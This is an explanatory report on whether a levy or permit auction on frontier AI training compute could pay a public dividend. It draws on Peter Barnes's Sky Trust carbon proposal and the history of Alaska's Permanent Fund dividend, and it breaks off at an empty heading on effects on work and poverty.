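# A Sky Trust for Frontier AI: Could a Levy on Training Compute Pay a Public Dividend?

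## Rent, levies and training compute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Building one takes an enormous amount of computation, or compute, and the few companies that do it now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. One idea for sharing the gains with the public comes from climate policy. In 1998 Peter Barnes, an American entrepreneur and writer, proposed a Sky Trust that would auction a limited number of permits to emit carbon and divide the proceeds equally among all citizens. A similar trust might charge the developers of the largest models for the compute they use in training and pay everyone a dividend. Judging whether this could work requires knowing how companies build models and what they pay to do so, as well as some ideas from public finance, starting with economic rent.

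### Economic rent

Economic rent is income from an asset beyond what is needed to bring it into use or keep it there. The normal return, by contrast, is the income an investor must expect for an investment to be worth making.

Suppose a company can build a data centre for $100 million, and investors could earn 10% a year on other projects of similar risk. Running the centre, and saving enough to replace worn-out chips, costs $30 million a year. The centre is worth building if customers will pay $40 million a year, which covers the costs and a normal return of $10 million. If anyone can build a rival centre, competition pushes customers' payments down to about $40 million, and the owner earns no rent, even though the accounts show a $10 million profit. Now suppose nobody can build another, because the chip factories are full or the government has stopped issuing licences. Customers bid against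 each other, and their payments rise to $55 million a year. The extra $15 million is rent, and because it arises from limited supply, economists call it scarcity rent.

A government could take that $15 million every year and the owner would still have been right to build. If it took $20 million, the owner would keep the existing centre open for the remaining $5 million, but an investor who expected the tax would not have invested the $100 million.

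The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that governments can tax rents without distorting investment decisions, which is why rents appeal to people who design taxes. In an economy full of AI, they would look for rents in unimproved land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits. Compute is not on their list, and they compare a tax on it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They also concede that rents are hard to tell apart from normal returns in practice. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies such a tax would reach.) AI rents, meaning profits in the industry above the normal return, could go to the chip designer, the cloud company or the developer, and how much of them comes from compute is disputed.

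### What a training run is

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips feed the model text and other data, have it predict what comes next, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the parameters are adjusted in favour of the attempts that succeed. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, whereas the cost of inference grows with use. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference to generate the model's attempts.

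Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure the amount of work done, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick, has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion simple (8-bit) operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 8,000 years at full speed. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the biggest runs of late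 2026 may well be larger.

Converting FLOP into money takes two further facts, the price of an hour on a chip and the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the main stage of training they assume a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second (at a higher numerical precision than the 8-bit figure above), utilisation between 15% and 35%, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs between about $120 million and $560 million. A charge per FLOP would be the same at both ends of that range, so it would add a much larger percentage to the costs of a developer that trains cheaply.

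Denain and Wu's main finding, that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending, matters even more for anyone who wants to charge for training. Before the run that produces a released model, a company pays for smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% went on final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but the gap is so large that "training compute" can mean two quite different things. At OpenAI in 2024, a levy on all the compute that went into building models would have had about ten times the base of a levy on final runs alone.

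### Who trains frontier models, and what they spend

Five developers do most of the work at the frontier. The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are in H100 equivalents and cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
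| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how they divide their chips between frontier models, advertising systems and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A levy on frontier developers and a levy on all AI chips would therefore differ greatly in size.

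The best dollar figures are for the two companies that rent their compute. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Early in 2026, it expected to spend $32 billion on training models that year and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a press account of internal documents. The 2026 training figure may be too low, because OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), though that report covers the company's cash as a whole, not just training.

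Anthropic's spending started lower and has grown faster. It came to $6.8 billion in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. According to the investment-research site Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter rate is close to $40 billion a year, but it again combines training with the cost of serving customers. Revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion.

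Both companies have also planned or promised far more for later years. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended share prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These are totals over many years, not annual budgets.

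### Who bears a charge

In economics, the incidence of a charge describes who bears its cost after prices, wages and profits have adjusted. The company that pays the charge to the government does not always bear that cost.

If the government charges every data centre like the one in the example $10 million a year, the owner in the crowded market pays it out of rent, because nobody can build a rival and the price is already $55 million, the most customers will bear. In the open market, where customers pay $40 million, the same charge wipes out the whole return on a $100 million investment. Existing centres stay open for a while, but investors stop building new ones. As the old centres close, supply tightens and the price rises to $50 million, at which point customers bear the whole charge.

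For compute, that customer is often an AI developer renting chips, which might in turn raise its subscription prices, accept a smaller profit or pay its researchers less. A new levy would quickly reach a developer that rents by the month, while under a long contract the effect would depend on whether the supplier had kept the right to pass on new taxes. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term deals, which it described as costing significantly more than the same compute under multi-year deals. A developer may also be able to move its training abroad, since training does not need to happen near customers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect taxes on capital to lead to tax havens and creative accounting unless governments cooperate.

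Economists disagree about whether to tax compute. Korinek and Lockwood object that compute is an input to production, so taxing it raises the cost of everything made with it and slows investment. For now, they would rather tax consumption and rents. Growiec and colleagues consider a later stage, in which AI can do every essential job. In their model, physical capital, including compute and robots, is then scarce and its owners receive nearly all income, while the base for a tax on AI services, such as a charge per token of output, shrinks. Only policies that reach the ownership of capital or the income from it would still reduce inequality. However, they deliberately leave markets and saving behaviour unspecified, so their model can't be used to estimate how much investment a compute tax would deter. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Korinek and Lockwood allow that governments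 may one day have to tax what autonomous AI systems accumulate.

### Setting a price or setting a quantity

The two basic ways to charge are a compute levy and a permit auction. A compute levy is a charge on each unit of computation, or on the chips or power that supply it. It fixes the price, and developers decide how much to compute. A permit auction sells a fixed number of rights to use or build something, and bidding sets the price.

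Suppose five developers each plan one large training run. After covering all costs and a normal return, they expect to earn $900 million, $500 million, $300 million, $150 million and $50 million. One government charges a levy of $200 million per run. Another auctions three permits, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. Then suppose all five expected earnings double or halve.

| | Levy of $200 million | Three permits |
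|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings halve | 2 runs, $400 million raised | 3 runs at $75 million each, $225 million raised |
| As first expected | 3 runs, $600 million raised | 3 runs at $150 million each, $450 million raised |
| Expected earnings double | 4 runs, $800 million raised | 3 runs at $300 million each, $900 million raised |

A government that knew the five figures in advance could get the same three runs with either a levy or permits. It does not know them, and if they differ from what it expected, the number of runs changes under the levy, while the price changes under permits. In this example, the dividend would have varied by a factor of four if paid from the permit auction and by a factor of two if paid from the levy. Both systems also stop some runs that would have been worth doing. In the middle row, the developers who expected $150 million and $50 million drop out under either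 system, and the public gets nothing from them.

A permit cap also makes something scarce by law, and so creates a scarcity rent that may not have existed before. This rent was central to Barnes's plan. Companies keep it if the government gives them the permits for free, whereas an auction moves much of it to the public.

### Five tests

The same five questions apply to an oil fund, a carbon charge and a compute levy, and the answers can differ a good deal even between schemes that look alike.

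1. What is charged for? It might be something that nobody made, like the atmosphere, or something that companies manufacture, like compute, or a permission that exists only because a law limits it. The unit matters too, since FLOP, chips, electricity and whole training runs are all possible bases.
2. Who pays in the end? The legal duty to pay is only the start of the answer.
3. How much does it raise? For a dividend the number that counts is the amount per person. There are roughly 340 million people in the United States, so each billion dollars a year pays each of them about $3.
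4. Who controls the money? A public trust holds assets or income for named beneficiaries and has a legal duty to serve them. A legislature can spend ordinary tax revenue on whatever it likes. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, may sit close to either, depending on its rules.
5. Does it last? A later government may cut the dividend or divert the money. The base can also shrink, if the resource runs out or if companies find a way to do without the thing that carries the charge.

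## The Sky Trust: Peter Barnes's design for the atmosphere

Barnes was a journalist and a businessman before he took up climate policy. He ran Working Assets, a company that sold credit cards and long-distance calls and gave 1% of its sales to nonprofit groups. He retired from it in 1995, as climate change was becoming a political issue. He kept asking who owned the sky. Legally nobody did, so anyone could dump carbon dioxide there for free. He often pointed out that if Waste Management, the rubbish company, owned the atmosphere, it would charge for dumping, as it does at its landfills. He designed the Sky Trust for the Corporation for Enterprise Development, a think tank. The trust would charge in the same way and pay the money to every American.

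Barnes also had a political reason for a dividend. In *Who Owns the Sky?*, an early pitch whose title he reused for a 2001 book, he warned that the "all pain, no gain" argument would defeat climate policy unless most Americans felt a benefit directly. He had in mind a yearly cheque, like the one Alaska has sent its residents from its oil wealth since 1982.

### How the money moves

The plan starts with a cap on the carbon that the United States may burn in a year. In his 2001 book, Barnes assumed that a treaty would one day assign the country a share of the world's emissions. The treaty under consideration was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which would have held American emissions to 93% of their 1990 level.

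The law would then require a permit for every ton of carbon in the fuel that companies sell. The permits apply "upstream", to the firms that bring coal, oil and gas into the economy, so drivers, factories and power stations don't need them. Tom Athanasiou's 2001 review of the book for EcoEquity, *Peter Barnes’ “Who Owns the Sky?”*, puts the number of such firms at a few thousand. Nobody has to measure what comes out of a chimney, because the carbon content of the fuel determines how many permits are needed. For the same amount of energy, oil contains about four-fifths as much carbon as coal, and natural gas about three-fifths, so coal would need the most permits and its price would rise fastest.

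Firms buy the permits at public auctions and can trade them afterwards. *Analyzing the Regional Effects of the Sky Trust Proposal* (2008) describes the auctions as annual or quarterly. Firms add the cost of the permits to the price of fuel, and the higher price leads people to drive less, insulate their homes or switch to a cleaner fuel.

The trust receives the auction money and divides it equally among citizens. Each citizen holds one share, which nobody can sell. Adults receive a yearly payment and pay income tax on it. Children's dividends go into tax-deferred savings accounts. Barnes wrote in a 1999 essay, available online from The American Prospect (2001), that every future adult would then start out with a nest egg.

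Two provisions would ease the transition. The first is a ceiling on the permit price, which Barnes took from a plan by four economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The ceiling starts at $25 per ton of carbon, about 6 cents per gallon of petrol, rises each year for five years and then expires. To keep the price from going higher, the trust must sell extra permits to anyone who offers the ceiling price, so emissions could exceed the cap during those years.

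The other provision is a transition fund for the people whom higher carbon prices would hurt most: coal miners who lose their jobs, farmers, long-distance truckers, and poor households in cold places. The fund takes 25% of the revenue in the first year, and its share falls by 2.5 percentage points a year. After ten years the fund closes and all the revenue goes to dividends. Athanasiou liked the fund but thought the ten-year limit implausible, because the shift away from fossil fuels would still be in its early stages. He was right, as coal, oil and gas still supply most of America's energy a quarter of a century later.

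The price ceiling also makes the early Sky Trust much smaller than its publicity implied. Americans were then burning about 1.5 billion tons of carbon a year. At $25 a ton, that raises some $37 billion, or about $100 per person after a quarter goes to the transition fund. EcoEquity gives a first dividend of $644 at the same $25 price, which can't be right. That figure seems to come from a different calculation, in which permits cost $191 a ton. If the ceiling rose by 7% a year, as Resources for the Future proposed, it would stand at about $35 when it expired. The permit price could then jump several-fold within months, which Congress seems unlikely to tolerate.

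### Who would gain and who would lose

The $191 figure comes from *Pie In the Sky?* (2001), a working paper by Barnes and the economist Marc Breslow. They wanted to know whether an equal dividend would make up for higher fuel prices, since fuel takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's.

They first needed a carbon price. Published estimates of the price that would meet the Kyoto target ranged from about $20 to more than $400 a ton of carbon. For their main case they used an estimate from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory of $191 a ton (about $52 per ton of carbon dioxide), which assumed that American firms could trade permits only with one another. At that price, permits for 1,249 million tons of carbon would bring in $238.7 billion a year, or $915 a person. All of these figures are in 1999 dollars, and a dollar buys roughly half as much today.

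Next they assumed that firms would pass the whole cost on to households. To divide it among income groups, they used an analysis of environmental taxes by Gilbert Metcalf of Tufts University, which drew on a 1994 survey of household spending. They scaled up his carbon-tax results so that the total matched their revenue, then subtracted each group's extra costs from its dividends. The last column of the table below shows the results if the government used the same money for tax cuts instead.

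| Tenth of households | Average income | Extra cost from higher prices | Dividends | Net effect, Sky Trust | Net effect, tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $6,884 | $1,158 | $1,512 | +$354 | −$516 |
| 2nd | $13,127 | $1,418 | $1,777 | +$359 | −$397 |
| 3rd | $20,453 | $1,800 | $2,034 | +$234 | −$266 |
| 4th | $28,107 | $2,085 | $2,358 | +$272 | −$217 |
| 5th | $35,900 | $2,089 | $2,393 | +$304 | +$100 |
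| 6th | $44,406 | $2,303 | $2,429 | +$126 | +$331 |
| 7th | $53,613 | $2,719 | $2,549 | −$170 | +$72 |
| 8th | $66,179 | $2,800 | $2,902 | +$102 | +$248 |
| 9th | $87,480 | $3,144 | $2,916 | −$228 | +$543 |
| Richest | $161,801 | $4,119 | $2,740 | −$1,378 | +$90 |

The poorest tenth of households gain 5.1% of their income, and the richest tenth lose 0.9%. The richest probably lose a smaller share than that, because federal statistics understate the highest incomes. Household dividends mostly rise with income because the trust pays each person and better-off households are larger, averaging 2.99 people in the richest tenth and 1.65 in the poorest. Household size also explains why the eighth tenth gains while the seventh loses. Barnes and Breslow suspected that ranking households by income per person would make the plan look more favourable to the poor.

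Most of the money goes back to the groups it came from. The average household pays about $2,360 in higher prices and receives about the same amount in dividends. Only about 7% of the total moves between tenths of the population, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the richest tenth. A dividend of $915 a person is therefore a poor measure of how much better off anyone would be.

Barnes and Breslow ran the numbers again with a lower and a higher carbon price.

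| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per ton | $83 | $191 | $296 |
| Assumption behind it | Rich countries under Kyoto trade permits with each other | Trade within the United States only | A different model, from Stanford University and the Electric Power Research Institute |
| Revenue per year | $103.7 billion | $238.7 billion | $367.7 billion |
| Dividend per person | $397 | $915 | $1,409 |
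| Poorest tenth, per household | +$154 | +$354 | +$547 |
| Richest tenth, per household | −$599 | −$1,378 | −$2,133 |

Barnes and Breslow concluded that the plan would help the poor whatever the carbon price, but their three cases don't really test this. They scaled a single spending pattern from the 1994 survey up and down, so the poorest households gain the same 39% of one person's dividend in each case. The cases differ only in how much money might change hands.

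The calculation has other weaknesses. Dividing $238.7 billion by $915 gives 261 million people, roughly the population in the mid-1990s, but the projection is for 2010, when the country had 309 million. The same revenue would then have paid about $770 each, though each person's share of the costs would also have been smaller. Because Barnes and Breslow scaled household costs to match the permit revenue, they left out what people spend or give up to burn less fuel, such as a new furnace or a trip not taken. They also assumed that fuel companies and their shareholders would bear none of the cost.

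The table's most serious omission is the transition fund, because the table assumes that every dollar goes out as dividends. In the first year only 75% would, so the poorest tenth of households would receive $1,134 against extra costs of $1,158, and every other group would lose more. On these figures, the poorest tenth would start to gain in the second year, when the dividend share reaches 77.5%, and the sixth tenth in the ninth year. Some households would get help from the transition fund, but even the poorest tenth as a group would gain only if more than three-quarters of the money went out in equal shares.

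Metcalf had proposed spending environmental tax revenue on lower payroll taxes, a bigger income tax credit for each family member and lower income tax rates. Scaled up to $238 billion, his package would give the poorest households $642 each and the richest $4,209. People with little income pay little tax, so they gain less from a cut, and the poorest 40 percent would end up worse off than before. But the Treasury could instead send everyone the same cheque. In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office analysed nearly the same plan, a permit auction with an equal payment to every household. These figures support equal payments whether the Treasury or a trust sends them, so Barnes needed a separate argument for the trust.

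### Why a trust

Barnes and Breslow saw three possible owners of the sky's capacity to absorb carbon: private companies, the federal government, and citizens through a trust.

Companies could cite a precedent for free carbon permits. When Congress capped sulphur emissions in 1990, it gave the permits to coal-burning utilities, roughly in proportion to their past pollution. Those permits were worth less than $2 billion a year, and because states regulated the utilities' prices, one could at least argue that customers would benefit. Carbon permits at $100 a ton would be worth $150 billion a year, and almost none of the fuel companies faced price regulation. Free permits would not keep fuel prices down, because a cap makes fuel scarcer and households pay the resulting scarcity rent whoever receives it. By Barnes's figures, as EcoEquity reports them, a giveaway would leave all but the richest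 fifth of Americans worse off, because the windfall would go to people who own energy shares.

Barnes and Breslow doubted that the government would share carbon money fairly, because it had often sold public land, timber, minerals and water for far less than they were worth. Barnes also worried that companies would press elected officials to cut a carbon tax year after year, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of his view. Congress would have to approve a trust only once, but supporters of a tax would have to defend it and its spending with every budget.

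In an endnote, Barnes and his co-author, Breslow, explain that Breslow was more optimistic that the government might favour the less affluent. Barnes hoped Breslow was right but didn't want to put "all your eggs—or dreams—in one basket".

A trust adds a legal duty, because a trustee, unlike an owner, can't do what he likes with an asset, Barnes argued in The American Prospect. The Sky Trust's trustees would have three binding duties: to preserve the current mix of gases in the atmosphere, to charge market prices for using it as a waste sink, and to distribute the income equally. *Capitalism 3.0* (Barnes, 2006) adds the general rules of trust law, under which trustees must be loyal only to the beneficiaries, must not run down the principal, and must open the accounts. A beneficiary or a state attorney general can sue the trustees, who then have to prove that they acted prudently.

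That offers real protection against careless or dishonest trustees, but much less against Congress, which would have to pass the law creating the trust and could later amend it. Barnes was relying on politics to deter Congress. He expected that once every citizen received a cheque, no later government would dare to stop the payments.

Barnes also claimed that the Sky Trust would not be a tax, because the government would neither collect nor spend the money, and that returning all of it would leave little or no drag on the economy. The first claim is about legal form. At $191 a ton, a driver pays roughly 46 cents more for a gallon of petrol whatever the charge is called. The second claim is partly right. The dividend restores people's spending power, but it doesn't cover the cost of replacing furnaces, vehicles and power stations sooner than their owners would have chosen.

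### What the trustees owe the sky

In 1999 Barnes thought that the duty to protect the atmosphere and the duty to pay people supported each other. A lower cap makes permits scarcer and more expensive, so citizens who want bigger dividends will want less pollution. This holds only up to a point, because halving the number of permits raises revenue only if the price more than doubles, which is less likely when people can easily switch to other energy. A country that burned no carbon would have no permit revenue to pay out. In a passage from *Capitalism 3.0* reproduced by Wealth and Want, Barnes accepts that permit revenue would eventually settle at a low level.

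By 2006 Barnes had ranked the trustees' duties, putting future generations first and making living citizens secondary beneficiaries. The trustees must not try to maximise revenue. They find a safe level of pollution and, on the advice of scientists, decide how many permits to sell, reducing the number each year until the country reaches that level. The earlier plan had taken the cap from a treaty. Barnes compared the trustees to the governors of the Federal Reserve, whom the president appoints but can't give orders to. This gives unelected trustees a great deal of power over the economy, and Barnes offers lawsuits as the remedy.

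Some critics disliked selling permits to pollute at all. *Cashing In on Air Pollution* (Engebretson, 2007) recounts the philosopher Michael Sandel's argument that a fee, unlike a fine, removes the stigma from pollution and makes it one more business expense. Barnes answered that companies had long treated pollution that way, and that the belief that nature is sacred was "no match for modern capitalism".

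A harder objection came from people who agreed with Barnes about the trust. They asked why a trust meant to protect the atmosphere should give its money to people who would spend some of it on things that take fuel to make. Future generations own the sky too, and a dividend paid today does nothing for them. The money could instead pay for clean technology that anyone may use without a licence fee, whereas private inventors would patent it and charge prices that might keep poorer countries burning coal.

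The cap deals with the first complaint, because if people spend their dividends on petrol, the permit price rises and total emissions stay the same. It also partly deals with the second, since future generations need a stable climate from the trust. It does not resolve the third, because an American cap does nothing about coal plants in other countries, and a high carbon price may not produce new technology fast enough. Barnes's own reply in 1999 was mostly about politics. He complained that liberals had lists of worthy programmes that would use up the revenue, which to him meant treating the commons as state property.

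Barnes later accepted a smaller share for dividends. In *Capitalism 3.0*, half the permit revenue pays dividends and half pays for public goods such as education and ecological restoration. Two years later, Barnes, Costanza and colleagues (2008) proposed an Earth Atmospheric Trust. The group included Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist best known for her studies of how communities manage commons. The trust would pay each person $71 to $285 a year and use the rest to restore the atmosphere, fund renewable energy and research, and pay for services such as absorbing carbon.

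Under the compromise, if the trust paid out only half of the $238.7 billion in the 2001 calculation, the poorest households would each lose about $400 a year instead of gaining $354, not counting any benefit they received from the public spending.

### Beyond the sky

*Capitalism 3.0* treats the atmosphere as one part of a larger commons, which Barnes defines as everything that people inherit or create together, including ecosystems, languages, science, laws and the internet. He had noticed the value of such things while running Working Assets. When the company considered going public, its banker explained that the listing alone would raise the value of its shares by 30%, because buyers pay more for shares they can easily resell. That premium came from the stock exchanges, the laws and the millions of other investors, rather than from anything the company had done, and Barnes thought that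 some of it belonged to everyone.

Barnes put the liquidity premium on all American shares at about $5 trillion, and proposed that listed companies pay for it by depositing 1% of their shares each year for ten years in an American Permanent Fund. Carbon revenue would finance the fund at first, and corporate dividends would do so later. This charge is for a benefit that society provides, whereas the sky charge was for using up something scarce. One company's listing doesn't use up the market's liquidity.

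Some of his other valuations are shakier. He valued the internet at $13 trillion by multiplying the $830 billion in revenue it generated in 2000 by 16.5, the average ratio of share prices to earnings. Earnings are what remains after costs, and for most companies they are a small fraction of revenue, so the method overstates the value several times over. The figure also doesn't show how much a trust could collect without harming the internet.

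Barnes did not want to charge for everything on the list. He wrote that natural gifts have limited capacities, so the institutions that manage them must be able to restrict their use. Ideas and culture don't run out, so the institutions that manage those should "maximize public access and minimize private tollbooths". By that rule, selling permits makes sense only for scarce things, which makes it a poor fit for the shared knowledge that AI models train on.

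Barnes's 2014 book, *With Liberty and Dividends for All*, argued for dividends because of what was happening to jobs. According to a summary by its publisher, Berrett-Koehler, automation, globalisation and winner-take-all markets mean that there will never again be enough well-paid work to sustain a large middle class. In an accompanying article, *Why you have the right to a $5K dividend from Uncle Sam*, Barnes (2014) estimated that payments from a range of shared assets could grow to about $5,000 a person a year. For the whole population that would have cost about $1.6 trillion, roughly 9% of American national income at the time. This was nearly seven times the carbon revenue in his 2001 calculation, so other assets would have to supply most of the money. He called the approach "predistribution", because businesses would pay for something they used and nobody would give up income already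 received. He would include the rich, even Bill Gates, because leaving out the richest few per cent saves little and a payment to everyone doesn't divide the country into givers and receivers.

In *Ours*, Barnes (2021) called the idea universal property, meaning assets that trusts hold for future generations and for all living people equally. He traces it to Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, a 1790s pamphlet that proposed taxing inherited land to give every young adult a sum of money. In an interview about the book, *The Problem of Ownership in Capitalism* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), he said such trusts would have to start small, after some crisis had made large changes possible, and grow over 40 or 50 years. His example was Social Security, the American state pension, which began with a 2% payroll tax and benefits of around $30 a month. He had already tried once to use a political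 opening, campaigning from 2008 to 2010 for a "cap and dividend" climate law.

Barnes does not seem to have said anything in public about AI. He comes closest in the 2014 book, where he writes about automation, and in a sentence from 2001, where he and Breslow suggest that technologies such as the internet and genetic engineering may reveal "yet unknown scarcities", as radio did, and that new trusts could follow. In the interview, shortly before he turned 80, he said he was done with economics.

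## The Alaska Permanent Fund: a dividend from oil

The Sky Trust never got past the design stage, but Alaska, Barnes's model for the yearly cheque, has paid its residents 45 dividends. Alaska's experience is the best available evidence of how people respond to such a payment and what a government does to it when the budget falls short.

### From royalty to dividend

The main oil fields on Alaska's North Slope lie under land that the state owns, so oil companies pay the state a royalty, a landowner's share of what they extract. Legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* by Jones and Marinescu (2022). Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require that at least 25% of the state's royalties, lease rents and similar mineral income go into a permanent fund. A later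 statute raises the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979. Taxes on oil production don't have to go into the fund. The governor's first draft would have saved only 10%, but of a wider base that included those taxes, according to a footnote in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

The fund has two accounts. The principal holds the royalties, and the state can't spend it without another constitutional amendment. The earnings reserve holds the investment income, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The state-owned Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation invests both accounts together. At the end of June 2026 they were worth $91.9 billion, according to its *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $73.8 billion of that was principal and $18.1 billion was in the reserve, counting unrealised gains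 in both. That is roughly $124,000 per resident. A fund that held as much for every American would need about $42 trillion.

Oil now accounts for little of the fund's growth. In the year to June 2026, royalties added $535 million, while the investments produced $8.2 billion in realised income.

The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid every adult $50 for each year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982, ruling that favouring long-time residents in this way violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Legislators replaced it with an equal payment to every resident.

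Under the formula that followed, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, moves half of that into a dividend account and divides it equally among everyone who qualifies. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion. 21% of that is $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people. Using five years of income reduces the effect of market swings on the dividend but doesn't remove it. The payment fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, then rose to $2,072 by 2015, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

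### How the dividend lost its protection

The legislature appropriated money for the dividend each year, apparently to avoid a conflict with the constitution. The payment still looked automatic, because the state followed the formula for more than thirty years.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state began covering large deficits from its savings. In May 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer to the dividend account, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected. An override required three-quarters of the legislature, and legislators never voted on one. Walker said the cut was necessary so that Alaska could keep paying dividends in the future, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

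State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment puts income from the fund into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The three argued that these words allowed the legislature to commit the income to dividends permanently, out of reach of yearly budgets and vetoes. The state's lawyers said another clause of the constitution bars the legislature from dedicating revenue to a special purpose. The constitution's framers had called such commitments "a fiscal evil" because they take control of spending away from elected officials. The state argued that the 1976 amendment exempted only the money going into the fund from this ban.

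The Alaska Supreme Court sided with the state in August 2017. It found almost no discussion of permanent commitments in the legislature's 1976 debates, and nothing in the ballot text or the newspapers that would have led voters to expect them. The committee chairs who handled the amendment had written that its wording would give later legislatures as much flexibility as possible, with a dividend as one option. The court concluded that the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

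In 2018 legislators passed Senate Bill 26, which limits how much the state withdraws from the fund each year. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years, and it fell to 5% in July 2021. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, so the state may draw $4.0 billion. The draw pays for dividends and government services, and it supplies more than half of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*.

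The legislators left the split between dividends and services to their successors, Alaska Public Media (2018) reported. The state was then spending $2.4 billion a year more than it took in. The Alaska Department of Law (2018) told the governor that, after the court's ruling, limits like the one on the draw could guide later legislatures but not bind them.

The table lists each dividend since 2015 with the draw for the same fiscal year. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are estimates based on slightly more than 600,000 recipients.

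| Year | Payment per person | Total paid | Total as a share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $1.33 billion | – |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $0.65 billion | – |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $0.70 billion | – |
| 2018 | $1,600 | $1.02 billion | 38% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $1.02 billion | 35% |
| 2020 | $992 | $0.63 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $1,114 | $0.71 billion | 23% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2.06 billion | 61% |
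| 2023 | $1,312 | $0.82 billion | 23% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $1.06 billion | 29% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $0.6 billion | about 16% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $0.7 billion | about 18% |

The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include a supplement for energy costs, so the underlying dividends were smaller. In 2025 the old formula would have paid each resident about $3,800, according to Fortune (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed roughly $3,900. The legislature settled on $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

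Barnes believed a universal cheque would last, and in Alaska that has been true only in the narrow sense that the payments have never stopped. By 2025 legislators were withholding nearly three-quarters of what the formula would have paid, and they had not needed to repeal any law to do it.

The principal has fared better, but it keeps its value against inflation only if the legislature tops it up from the earnings reserve each year. In the year to June 2026 the legislature did not make that transfer, which the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation put at $1.5 billion. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and limit the yearly draw. The corporation expects this to extend constitutional protection to 95% of the fund. The legislature would still decide how to divide the draw, so the dividend would be no safer than it is now.

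### Effects on work and poverty

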